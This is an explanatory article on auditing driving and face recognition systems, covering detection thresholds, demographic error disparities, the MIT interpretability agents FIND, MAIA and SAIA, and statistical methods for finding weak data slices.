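# Using AI to audit driving and face recognition systems before release

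## What perception systems do, how they fail, and what an audit looks for

A perception system is software that turns data from a camera or another sensor into a judgement about the world, such as "pedestrian here" or "same person". Cars with automatic braking or self-driving functions use perception systems to find people, vehicles and signs. Phones, border gates and police forces use them to compare faces. Auditing such a system means checking it systematically against its maker's claims or against a standard that others expect it to meet. People have traditionally chosen the test images, labelled them and counted the errors by hand. Researchers and companies now give parts of this work to an AI auditor, which is an AI model, or a program built on one, that designs, runs or judges tests of another AI system, called the system under test.

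A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built agents out of language models that run experiments on other models. In January 2024, *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024), written for the university, reported that the group wanted automated procedures that could "eventually help people audit systems" for tasks like driving or face recognition, and so find failure modes, hidden biases and surprising behaviour before deployment. The group hoped one day to have nearly autonomous auditors, with human scientists providing oversight and guidance.

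### From image to action

An object detector works on one image at a time. Its neural network has been trained on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. Given a new image, the network outputs a list of boxes, each with a label ("person", "car") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software then drops every box whose score is below a set threshold. In a self-driving car, the remaining boxes go to the planning software, which works out a path and a speed and sends commands to the brakes and steering.

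Two things can go wrong at the threshold. A missed detection is a real pedestrian for whom no box survives. A false alarm is a surviving box with no pedestrian in it. Suppose a camera records a street with five pedestrians, and the detector gives them scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. It also puts "person" boxes around a poster of a man (0.70), a post box (0.50) and a bush (0.20). The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

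| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0 of 5 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold finds more people but also produces more phantom detections. No threshold eliminates both missed people and phantoms, because the poster scores higher than two real people, and only a detector with better scores could fix that. A threshold of 0.35 isn't a safe choice either, since a car that brakes hard for a poster endangers whoever is driving behind it.

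Counting the misses takes one more decision, namely how close a box must be to the person to count as a hit. Testers mostly use a ratio called intersection over union: the area that the detector's box shares with the hand-drawn box, divided by the area that the two cover together. If the detector's box has the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left, the ratio is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. With the customary cut-off of 0.5 the detector has found the pedestrian. With a stricter cut-off of 0.75 it has missed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, use 0.5 and define the miss rate as

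miss rate = 1 − TP / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of pedestrians the detector found and FN the number it missed. The choice of cut-off looks like a technicality, but one well-known result about skin tone depends on it.

Face recognition is structured differently, because no particular person is built into the software. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps. The system finds the face in a photograph, and a neural network converts it into a feature vector, a list of numbers that carries information about identity. The system does the same with a second photograph, compares the two vectors and outputs a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person.

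A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold. A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, the same trade-off as in the pedestrian example. The system's owner sets the threshold. In his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) calls the false match rate an instrument of security policy. He gives the example of unlocking a phone with Face ID, for which Apple states a false match rate of about one in a million.

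Which error matters more depends on the use. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can try again, but a false match lets a stranger in. When the police or a visa office searches a database for a face, a false match can lead to an accusation or a deportation. For these searches, testers measure the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return at least one candidate.

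### Kinds of failure

A single error rate for a whole test set shows little about where the errors fall. Two detectors can each miss 5% of pedestrians, one at random and the other because it fails on nearly everyone in a certain kind of jacket. An audit is meant to find the second kind of pattern.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested automatic emergency braking on pedestrian dummies. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that clothing which makes people conspicuous to human drivers may hide them from the cars. In the dark, some systems did worse with a dummy wearing reflective strips than with one dressed all in black. David Kidd, who wrote the study, said in a statement quoted by Safety + Health Magazine that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors", but the test measured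 whether the whole car braked, so it can't settle which component was at fault. This is a systematic miss, in which the system repeatedly fails to handle an identifiable set of people, here including roadway workers.

Attribute reliance is a model's dependence on a visual feature that should not decide its answer, such as eyeglasses in face recognition. Most false matches arise because two people have similar faces, but according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running page of test results, glasses or reflections can in principle cause them too, in ways specific to one algorithm. Two strangers in similar heavy frames might then get a high similarity score because of the frames. An error rate alone would not reveal this, so an auditor has to suspect the glasses and compare scores with and without them.

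Other failures come from inputs outside the range that the developers had in mind. Grother shows that face images as small as 32 by 24 pixels can yield high similarity scores for different people, so an operator would be wrong to assume that a poor image causes at worst a false non-match. He advises keeping such anomalous inputs out of the network. Turning the head away from the camera raises the rates of both false matches and false non-matches, and no adjustment of the threshold can undo both increases.

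Failures that arise only when perception and planning interact are the hardest to find by looking at images. Suppose a pedestrian's score hovers around the threshold, so that the detector reports her in one frame and drops her in the next. If the planning software ignores any object until it has appeared in several consecutive frames, as a precaution against braking for false detections, the car never brakes, even though a tester counting frames would record that the detector finds her half the time. In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian, and *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) attributes the accident to a low-confidence detection. But a low score does harm only through how the rest of the software uses it, and testing that requires running the components together.

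### Unequal error rates

Auditors have studied differences in error rates between groups of people for longer than any other failure. In face recognition, these differences can be large. Grother reports results for one algorithm at one threshold, set to give about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, the algorithm falsely matched two different men about once in 24,000 comparisons. Among men of the same age born in Ghana, it did so once in 1,550, about 15 times as often.

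Nearly all face recognition systems in use apply a single fixed threshold to everybody, so Grother and colleagues ask testers to report both error rates for each group at that threshold. Many academic studies instead hold the false match rate constant and compare only false non-matches, which hides differences in false match rates like the one between the Polish and Ghanaian figures. The two errors also tend to have different causes. According to NIST, false non-matches depend heavily on photography. Bad lighting under-exposes dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or short people at an awkward angle. Better cameras would help with these problems but do little about the differences in false matches, which occur even when the pictures are good, possibly because the developer's training images contained too few people from some groups.

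*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an older study that is still often cited, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

These programs classified single photographs and did not compare faces, so the study did not test face recognition, although many people later cited it as if it had. Partly to fill that gap, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs, and they found a different pattern of disparity. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photographs, false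 matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which fits the explanation that training data contributes to the disparity. A few highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false matches, so the disparity is not inherent to the technology.

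For cars, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well detectors found pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. It used average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. Under a strict overlap test (0.75), eight detectors averaged 67.1 for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9 for darker-skinned ones, but under a looser test (0.5) they averaged 92.0 and 91.4.

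So the detectors mostly found both groups, and the gap was in how tightly the boxes fitted. A loose box may still give a car the wrong position for a person, but that is a much smaller claim than saying cars fail to detect dark-skinned people. The comparison also included only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. The researchers estimated that they would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians to confirm a true gap of five points. The gap remained when they removed people who were partly hidden, and they found no evidence that time of day explained it.

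Later work has mostly focused on age rather than skin tone. Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on four sets of street images, counting a hit at an overlap of 0.5. Miss rates were 30.2% for lighter-skinned and 29.7% for darker-skinned pedestrians, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three of the detectors did show a significant gap of two to four points, and all three missed lighter-skinned pedestrians more often. These results don't contradict those of Wilson and colleagues, who also found almost no gap under this looser test.

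The eight detectors missed 43.9% of children on average, compared with 23.8% of adults, and they missed significantly more children than adults in 30 of the 32 pairings of a detector with a set of images. Even a detector that missed only about 5% of adults missed 26% of children. Li and colleagues suspect this is because children fill smaller bounding boxes, and detectors generally have trouble with small objects. The detectors missed women and men at similar rates by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

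Even if size explains the result for children, the danger to a child in the road is the same. Engineers still need to know the cause, because poor detection of small objects and a shortage of children in the training data need different remedies. More generally, a model may do worse on a group because of something about the group, or because that group happens to appear in more crowded scenes with more people partly hidden. *ICON²* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tries to control for such confounders in driving data before attributing the difference to bias. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) audits pose, measuring miss rates by the position of legs and elbows, the direction the body faces and which joints are out of view. Testers call any describable group of inputs a slice, whether or not it is demographic.

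### Access and timing

What an auditor can find depends on how much access the system's owner allows. With black-box access, the auditor sees only outputs, feeding in images and recording the boxes or scores that come back. That is enough to count misses by age or false matches by country of birth. White-box access adds the model's parameters and, in a fuller version, its source code and training procedure. An auditor with this access can look for the part of a network that responds to eyeglasses, for example, instead of inferring from scores that it exists. Gordon reports that the MIT group was developing tools for both settings. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) treats output access as the bare minimum and holds that the level of access should match the question under audit. He also mentions the training data, which an outsider may need to see to explain a failure.

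Outsiders often do not get even the minimum. Wilson and colleagues worked with publicly available research detectors. Their university, Georgia Tech, acknowledged that they could not examine the models and training data that the self-driving industry uses. NIST has better access to face recognition algorithms because developers submit them for testing. It runs them as black boxes on photographs that the developers never see.

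Before release, testers have to construct inputs that resemble the expected use, which lets them stage rare and dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen on a public road. An outside auditor can take part at this stage only if the company invites one or the law requires it. Monitoring after release examines what the system did in use, either continuously, at intervals or in response to an incident. It catches situations that no tester thought of, but somebody may have been hurt by then.

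A good result before release also applies only to the version and images tested. The algorithms in NIST's 2019 study were prototypes, not necessarily products on sale. Grother and colleagues advise operators of face recognition systems to measure how the algorithm they use performs on the photographs they take.

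## AI agents that run experiments on a vision model

Checking a model for attribute reliance by hand, as in the eyeglasses example, is slow, and the person checking must first suspect a particular cue. Since 2023 the MIT group has been trying to get a language model to both suggest cues and test them. The researchers set up the language model as an agent, which means they connect it to a set of tools, run the short programs it writes and return the results to it so that it can choose the next experiment.

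The group's first agent (2023) worked on words and numbers, and MAIA (2024) worked on images. SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, came out in October 2025 and looks specifically for attribute reliance. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. (Christy Li, the first author, is not the Li who compared miss rates for children and adults.)

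### One investigation, step by step

An investigation starts with a model and a target concept, say "suit". The agent can submit any image and gets back only the model's score for "suit". In the prompt, Li and colleagues instruct the agent to find features that raise or lower this score in images that contain a suit. They suggest looking at four things: the setting, the people, technical factors such as lighting and camera angle, and features that often accompany suits. The wording presupposes that there is a bias to find.

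The agent then writes a short program that calls one or more tools. In the suit investigation, it first called a tool that runs the model over ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, and returns the 15 real photographs that score highest. Another tool summarises in words what a set of images has in common. From this summary the agent lists hypotheses, for example that black suits score higher, or that suits in offices do.

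To test a hypothesis, the agent needs new pictures. It can use an image generator to draw one from a text description, or an image editor to change one thing in an existing picture, such as the colour of a jacket. Edits give better evidence because they isolate the change. If the vision model's score falls when only the jacket has changed, the jacket is very probably the cause, whereas two newly generated pictures also differ in the face, the light and the background. But the editor sometimes fails to follow its instructions, particularly when asked to remove something, so the agent is prompted to write "replace the tie with ..." and never "remove the tie".

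After the agent gets the scores, it writes an analysis, revises its list of hypotheses and writes code to run more tests. When it has no hypotheses left to test, it describes the bias in a sentence or two.

A conference poster by Li and colleagues describes the suit investigation. The top photographs scored 0.82, 0.79 and 0.75. After testing black suits and corporate settings, the agent concluded that the model relied on corporate settings. But in new test images, some suits in offices scored low and some suits elsewhere scored high. In a second round, the agent tested the camera angle and then the sex of the wearer, and concluded that the model relied on men. The images it expected to score high got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those it expected to score low got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17. The group's set of test models does include a suit detector with a planted preference for men. The agent probably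 settled on offices first because pictures of offices often show men in suits.

### The earlier agents: FIND and MAIA

Researchers need to know the right answers to grade an agent's conclusions, but nobody knows them for a trained network. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND*, a set of more than 2,000 small functions whose rules they wrote themselves. One function returns a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined". Others do arithmetic, rearrange letters or score how closely a word relates to a hidden topic. An agent built on GPT-4 could run each function on any inputs it chose and then had to describe the rule.

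In one published run, the hidden topic was road transport. The agent first tried a few ordinary words, and "car" scored 0.98 while "cat" and "house" scored close to zero. It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.95, while "boat" and "helicopter" scored close to zero. The agent concluded that the function picks out ground transport. This is nearly right, but "train" had scored only 0.13, so the agent should have narrowed its answer to road transport.

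The agent did worse in a run on a numerical function whose value falls steeply around x = 5.7. It sampled every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. The drop was visible in the data, but the agent reported that it lay between −6 and 0. The experiment was well designed, but the agent misread the result, so more data would not have helped.

The best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions in the whole set. It often overlooked a small region where the rule breaks down, such as the South American exception, and a bias affecting one group of people would take the same form. It also searched too narrowly, tending to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which are no help in identifying a function tuned to spiders or to *The New York Times*. On the hidden-topic functions it succeeded 56% of the time. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it a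 few inputs to start from, including two related to the topic, this rose to 89%, the same as for a model that only read such inputs and ran no experiments. Experiments did help on the functions built from facts, such as countries and capitals, where an agent with starting examples succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 74% for a model that only read them.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to images with an agent called MAIA. It introduced the tools described above, including a describer that is shown the images but not the hypotheses, to guard against confirmation bias. MAIA's main task was to label single units, the elements inside a network that each respond to some pattern in an image. To test the labels, the group built 85 artificial units that respond to known patterns, such as stripes. Crowdworkers saw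 the true pattern and two competing descriptions and chose the closer one. They chose MAIA's description over that of MILAN, an older method that labels top-scoring images without experimenting, in 73% of comparisons. They chose it over descriptions by human experts who had used the same tools in 53%.

The experts labelled only a quarter of the units, and they beat MILAN in 83% of comparisons, ten percentage points more than MAIA did, so that second figure doesn't establish that MAIA outperformed the experts.

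The other result came closer to auditing. Rott Shaham and colleagues took a classifier of four dog breeds, trained on pictures that paired each breed with a kind of background, and tested it on pictures with the backgrounds changed. It was right on 73.1% of them. The group preselected 50 informative units from the 512 in the classifier's last layer, and MAIA ran experiments on each to see whether it responded to the dog regardless of background. MAIA kept 22 units, and a simple classifier using only those 22 was right on 83.7% of the test pictures.

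Using fewer units doesn't explain the gain, because 22 random units gave 0.705 and 22 chosen by a standard statistical method from the same unbalanced data gave 0.757. That method reached 0.865 with balanced data, in which breeds and backgrounds were properly mixed. A team that can collect balanced pictures therefore doesn't need MAIA for this job, but MAIA is useful when nobody has such pictures or when nobody knows yet which background to balance.

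The percentages were measured with GPT-4 and an image generator that are both long out of date. MAIA did better when the group gave it a stronger image generator, so some of its earlier errors came from bad images.

### How SAIA checks its conclusion

Unlike MAIA, which stopped when it reached a conclusion, SAIA tests its conclusion before stopping. A separate language model uses the conclusion to write descriptions of twenty images, all containing the target object. Ten include the suspected cue and should score high, while the other ten leave it out. An image generator creates the pictures, and the system under test scores them. If the average scores of the two groups differ enough, the investigation ends. Otherwise, the agent receives the images and their scores, along with ten top-scoring real photographs, and begins another round.

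When investigating a teddy bear detector, for example, the agent first concluded that the model relied on educational settings. But one picture that should have scored high if so got only 0.41. Pictures of a child with the bear had scored highest, while classrooms without people had scored only moderately well. The agent next hypothesized that the detector relied on the child, which was close to the truth, since the benchmark's teddy bear detector has a planted preference for young people.

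Li and colleagues limit the agent to ten rounds, after which it returns the best-fitting conclusion. Most investigations stop after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3 in language model fees, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

To grade a finished conclusion they use the predictiveness score, the share of new test images on which an auditor's explanation correctly predicts a high or low model score. With ten images of each kind it is

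predictiveness score = (H + L) / 20,

where H is the number of supposedly high-scoring images that do score above a cut-off and L is the number of supposedly low-scoring images that fall below it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight of the ten "high" images clear the cut-off and nine of the ten "low" images stay under it. The score is 17/20, or 0.85.

A worthless explanation scores about 0.5 rather than 0. If the cue makes no difference and a share q of all images clears the cut-off, then H is about 10q and L is about 10(1 − q), which sum to 10 for any q. With only twenty images, scores also vary by chance. If half of all images clear the cut-off, a worthless explanation will score 0.70 or more about once in 17 attempts. The best of ten worthless explanations has a 45% chance of scoring at least 0.70, so it is worth scoring the best one again on new images.

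The score has another weakness that more images would not fix. It measures how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on generated images, so if the generator always draws two cues together, explanations based on either cue will score equally well. Li and colleagues found that their image generator almost always drew a man when prompted for "a person wearing a tie". From such images, an auditor can't tell whether the model prefers men or something else that appears with them.

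### Models with planted reliances

To test SAIA, the group built 130 models with known faults. Each combines an ordinary object detector with a second model that checks for a cue. For example, a bird detector built to rely on beaches looks for a bird and then for a beach. If it finds a bird but no beach, it lowers the score.

The cues the models rely on fall into 18 categories: male, female, young and old people near the object, five colours, two materials, six settings (kitchen, living room, office, wilderness, city and beach) and the object's state, such as an umbrella being open. The group reversed the usual association in about 30 of the models, so an agent that merely repeats stereotypes would get these wrong. One example is an apron detector that gives higher scores to aprons worn by men.

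A parameter called α sets how strong the planted reliance is, and the published accounts of it conflict. In the main text of the paper, Li and colleagues multiply the score by α when the cue is missing, and also state that a larger α means a stronger reliance. Both can't be true, since multiplying by 0.9 hardly changes a score. The appendix doesn't settle the matter. It labels α = 1 as "no discount", yet it also describes accuracy as collapsing once α goes above 0.5. The poster by Li and colleagues has a formula that makes sense of the results:

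- with the object and the cue present, the score is the detector's own score;
- with the object present and the cue missing, it is (1 − α) × the detector's score;
- with the object absent, it is a random number between 0 and 0.1.

For example, a bird that the detector scores at 0.80 on the beach would score 0.40 elsewhere if α is 0.5 and 0.08 if α is 0.9, the two values the group tested. At 0.9, a bird in a forest scores about the same as no bird at all, so the "strong" reliances in this benchmark are extreme. Ordinary testing would probably catch a detector in real use that scored its object at zero whenever the background was wrong, so the results at α = 0.5 are more relevant to the faults an auditor is likely to meet.

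SAIA's average predictiveness score rose over the rounds at both settings and ended above those of three alternatives: a MILAN-style description of the top-scoring images, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) but no self-check, and the best of ten such MAIA-style runs. The last comparison is the most informative because it suggests that SAIA gains from learning why a conclusion failed, not just from having more attempts. Scores were lower at α = 0.5 and for the reversed stereotypes, though they still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's own biases lower the scores for the reversed stereotypes.

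However, SAIA's self-check and the predictiveness score are nearly the same test, so an agent that works to pass the self-check should also score well on predictiveness. To avoid this problem, a second comparison used GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 was given the planted reliance and two descriptions of it, one by SAIA and one by an alternative, and chose the closer description. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, which is a real but modest advantage. GPT-4 had to choose even when both descriptions were right, which pulls the percentage towards 50%, and the published figures don't show how often this happened.

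All 130 models in the benchmark have a planted fault, so it can't measure how often SAIA reports a reliance in a model that has none. SAIA is prompted to find a bias, which might lead it to report one that isn't there. However, MAIA reported uniform behaviour for some classes, such as flagpoles, when given a similar task on an image classifier.

Real models can depend on more than one cue, so the researchers built ten more detectors with two planted cues each. Five required both cues, for example that a bench be wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both cues in four of these five. In the other five, either cue was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. The MAIA-style agent did not find both cues in any of the ten. With only five detectors of each kind, one different outcome would change a success rate by 20 percentage points.

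The either-or case is harder because the score falls only when both cues change at once. If the agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach and makes the bench metal, the score stays high because of the beach. If it moves the wooden bench to a street, the score stays high because of the wood. Each experiment alone seems to show that the cue it tested doesn't matter. Li and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the agent stopping once it has found one cue. But by their count, SAIA found neither cue in three of the five models, so early stopping can't be the main problem. For the bench, it concluded that the detector preferred traditional park benches with backrests, which are often wooden, in natural settings.

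The group also sabotaged the image generator. When they replaced half of SAIA's image requests with blank ones, so that unrelated pictures came back, SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and changed its approach or discarded the pictures. They then varied the share of men in the generator's pictures of people from none to all, and SAIA still identified a tie detector's planted bias toward men. It needed more rounds when the generator had the same bias.

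### Crosswalks, cyclists and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues ran SAIA on a version of YOLOv8, an openly available object detector, that they describe as trained for autonomous driving. They report that the detector relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. SAIA also concluded that it favours cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle. They also ran SAIA on CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, and found that it recognises teachers partly by their classrooms.

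To check these conclusions, the group compared average scores for pictures with the alleged cue and pictures without it, first on generated images and then on real ones:

| Model and target | Generated images, with / without cue | Real images, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
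| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |

CLIP's scores are on a different scale from YOLOv8's, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

All the differences are in the direction SAIA predicted, and the difference for pedestrians is large. It doubles on real images, from 0.21 to 0.42. However, the group selected some real photographs that had the cue and others that lacked it, instead of editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs, and photographs chosen this way differ in many other respects. People on a crosswalk are often close to the camera, in full view and in daylight on a city street. Someone at the edge of a country road may be far away, half hidden and small in the picture, which makes them harder to detect. The larger gap on real images may reflect these differences rather than a stronger dependence on painted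 stripes. The appendix also does not give the number of images used for the averages.

The crosswalk stripes may not be the cue either. On their poster, Li and colleagues word the same conclusion differently, writing that YOLOv8 relies on "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which describes both a posture and a place. People crossing in front of a car are usually side-on and on a crosswalk, so the two appear together in most street pictures. To separate them, a tester would need images of side-on and front-facing people, each on and away from a crosswalk, ideally made by editing the same photographs. If posture turned out to be the cause, the fix would be to add training pictures of people facing the camera, and adding pictures of people crossing away from crosswalks would help little.

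The generated images barely support the conclusion for cyclists, with values of 0.35 and 0.32. On real images, the more striking value is 0.18, for cyclists seen from the angles the detector supposedly favours.

With any threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, the detector missed the pedestrians in most of the real photographs without the cue. Those photographs averaged 0.07, and scores can't be negative, so at most 14% of them can have reached 0.5 and at most 28% can have reached 0.25. The generated images don't support the same conclusion, because an average of 0.33 could mean that every pedestrian scored 0.33. A threshold of 0.25 would then catch them all, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch none.

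A low score can also have two causes. The detector may propose a box around the person but give it too little confidence, or it may never propose a box. Lowering the threshold helps only with the first problem. *ContextShift*, a benchmark from June 2026, changes an object's surroundings but not the object itself, and separates these two effects. It also treats context as generally helpful for detection, so we should expect a good detector to depend somewhat on surroundings. In traffic, this dependence is still a poor tradeoff, because drivers expect people on crosswalks and need the most help with those who step out elsewhere.

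These results don't give a rate of misses on real roads. That would require knowing how often people cross away from crosswalks where the car drives, and how the rest of the car behaves. A car's camera captures a pedestrian in many successive frames, and the car may also have radar or laser sensors. SAIA's score for a picture is the highest confidence the detector gives to any person in it, so in a crowded street one obvious pedestrian can produce a high score even if the detector missed the others. The experiments didn't involve a car, but the finding gives a test team a good reason to put a dummy on a track, on a painted crossing and then away from one, much as IIHS did with reflective clothing. Li and colleagues describe SAIA's purpose only as bringing dependencies to light, and leave it to practitioners to judge whether they do harm.

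### Successors in 2026

*AnyBottle* (October 2026) runs MAIA's loop on local models to label visual concepts. It uses the same tools for fetching, generating and editing images, with a limit of 25 rounds.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) criticises MAIA and its open version, OpenMAIA, as complex workflows that are themselves hard to interpret. It proposes a simpler method without an editor, a describer or free-form programs. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given a list of concepts that have already activated a unit, along with their scores, and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, and the unit's average response to them is added to the list as its score. After ten proposals, the language model suggests a broader concept that covers the best three. For one unit, the loop started from the label "pool table" and arrived at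 "weightlifting", and the broader concept was "physical exercise".

Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the labels by AUC, the chance that a picture of the named concept activates the unit more than a comparison picture does, where 0.5 is guessing. On a vision transformer, a common type of image network, LINE scored 0.94 and the next best method scored 0.79. The main comparison includes three labelling methods but not MAIA or SAIA, so it doesn't show that LINE's simpler loop beats those agents. LINE looks for whatever activates a unit most, but an auditor of a pedestrian detector cares more about the people who get low scores. SAIA tests both high and low scores.

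*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes a related criticism of MAIA and similar methods. They focus on the images that activate a unit most, but some units may have no well-defined function, and a plausible label for such a unit would be meaningless. The proposed remedy, similar to SAIA's self-check, is to build new inputs from the hypothesised concept and test whether the unit responds as expected.

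An auditor with white-box access can do without test images of this kind. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) measures how strongly each internal concept of a vision transformer contributes to a class such as "hummingbird", and how often the concept appears with that class in three image collections. A concept that contributes strongly but rarely appears with the class may be a spurious cue. The method doesn't require a person or an AI to guess the cue first, a requirement that was the FIND agent's weak point. It could also give SAIA hypotheses to test on images. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss combining internal and behavioural evidence more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals.

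Newer language models still fall short of human experts at working with a model's internals. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agent configurations 20 tasks that involved finding features inside a model and using them to steer its output. The agents made real discoveries and came close to experts at telling a target concept from similar ones, but remained well behind at steering. To test whether running experiments improves an agent's explanations at all, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares a research agent with a model that reads a fixed set of results once.

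*LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (2026) uses similar components to test a lane-following system. A language model specifies a fault in the camera image, and an image generator produces pictures with that fault. The system then has to keep its lane using those pictures.

The MAIA and SAIA experiments used only research models or openly available ones, not the software of any car on sale. An investigation costs only $3, but SAIA needs a numerical score for each image. A manufacturer can read that score from its own detector, while an outsider testing a finished car can see only whether it brakes. SAIA would also need some redesign for face recognition, because it is built for models that score one image at a time and a face matcher scores two photographs against each other. The agent would have to change the glasses in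 one or both photographs and keep track of whose face is in each.

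## Finding the groups of images on which a model fails

The MIT agents make their own test images. Most developers also have thousands of real images labelled by people. A second family of methods, called slice discovery, searches these for groups of images, or slices, on which the system under test makes unusually many errors.

The hardest groups to find are those that nobody has marked. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, so they often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. If the records don't mention drains, nobody can look up the error rate for patients without one.

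An auditor of a pedestrian detector first represents each labelled pedestrian in a form that a program can compare. This can be an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture and that is similar for similar pictures, or a set of attributes, such as "adult, dark clothing, partly hidden". The program then clusters pedestrians with similar embeddings, or groups those who share certain attributes, and compares each group's miss rate with the overall rate. Clusters have no names, so a person or a language model has to describe what the members of each one have in common. The auditor then gathers new images that fit the description and checks whether the detector fails on those too.

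### Telling a weak slice from bad luck

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 5% of pedestrians overall and a search finds a slice of 200 pedestrians with 30 misses. At the overall rate, the slice would have about 10. That number would typically vary by about 3 by chance (the square root of 200 × 0.05 × 0.95), and only about one in 11 million such slices would have 30 or more misses. If the auditor had picked this slice in advance, they could safely conclude that the detector really does worse on it.

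But a search tries many slices and reports the worst. Testers usually accept a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. In a slice of 200, 16 misses are enough to meet this standard. If an auditor tests 1,000 slices this way and the detector is equally good on all of them, it will still look weak on about 50. With n two-valued attributes, there are 2n² slices defined by one or two of them, so just 23 attributes give 1,058 slices. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that even eight tests have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of producing at least one false alarm.

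The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 slices, the threshold becomes 0.005%, so a slice of 200 images needs at least 25 misses to be flagged. The slice with 30 misses is well above that. However, a slice with a true miss rate of 10%, twice the overall rate, would have about 20 misses and would usually not be flagged.

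The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported slices, here to 5%. For each slice, the auditor computes the probability of getting a result at least as bad by chance, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. The smallest has a limit of 0.05/1,000, the second 2 × 0.05/1,000, and so on. The auditor reports the last slice whose probability is within its limit, and every slice before it. If that last slice is the 40th, its limit is 0.002, so 21 misses are enough. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, which matters because slices overlap. For example, "adults in dark clothing" and "adults at night" share many pedestrians.

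Slice Finder, the program by Chung and colleagues, uses another correction, alpha-investing. Each test uses up part of an allowance for error, and each confirmed slice adds to it, so the program can test slices as it finds them. The program also requires the difference to be large, measured in standard deviations. For misses in the 200-pedestrian slice, the difference is about 0.34 by this measure, between the usual values for "small" (0.2) and "medium" (0.5), even though the miss rate has tripled. A team testing a car would do better to set its minimum in terms of the miss rate. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines a significance test with a minimum slice size, and this minimum saves computation but leaves out rare groups.

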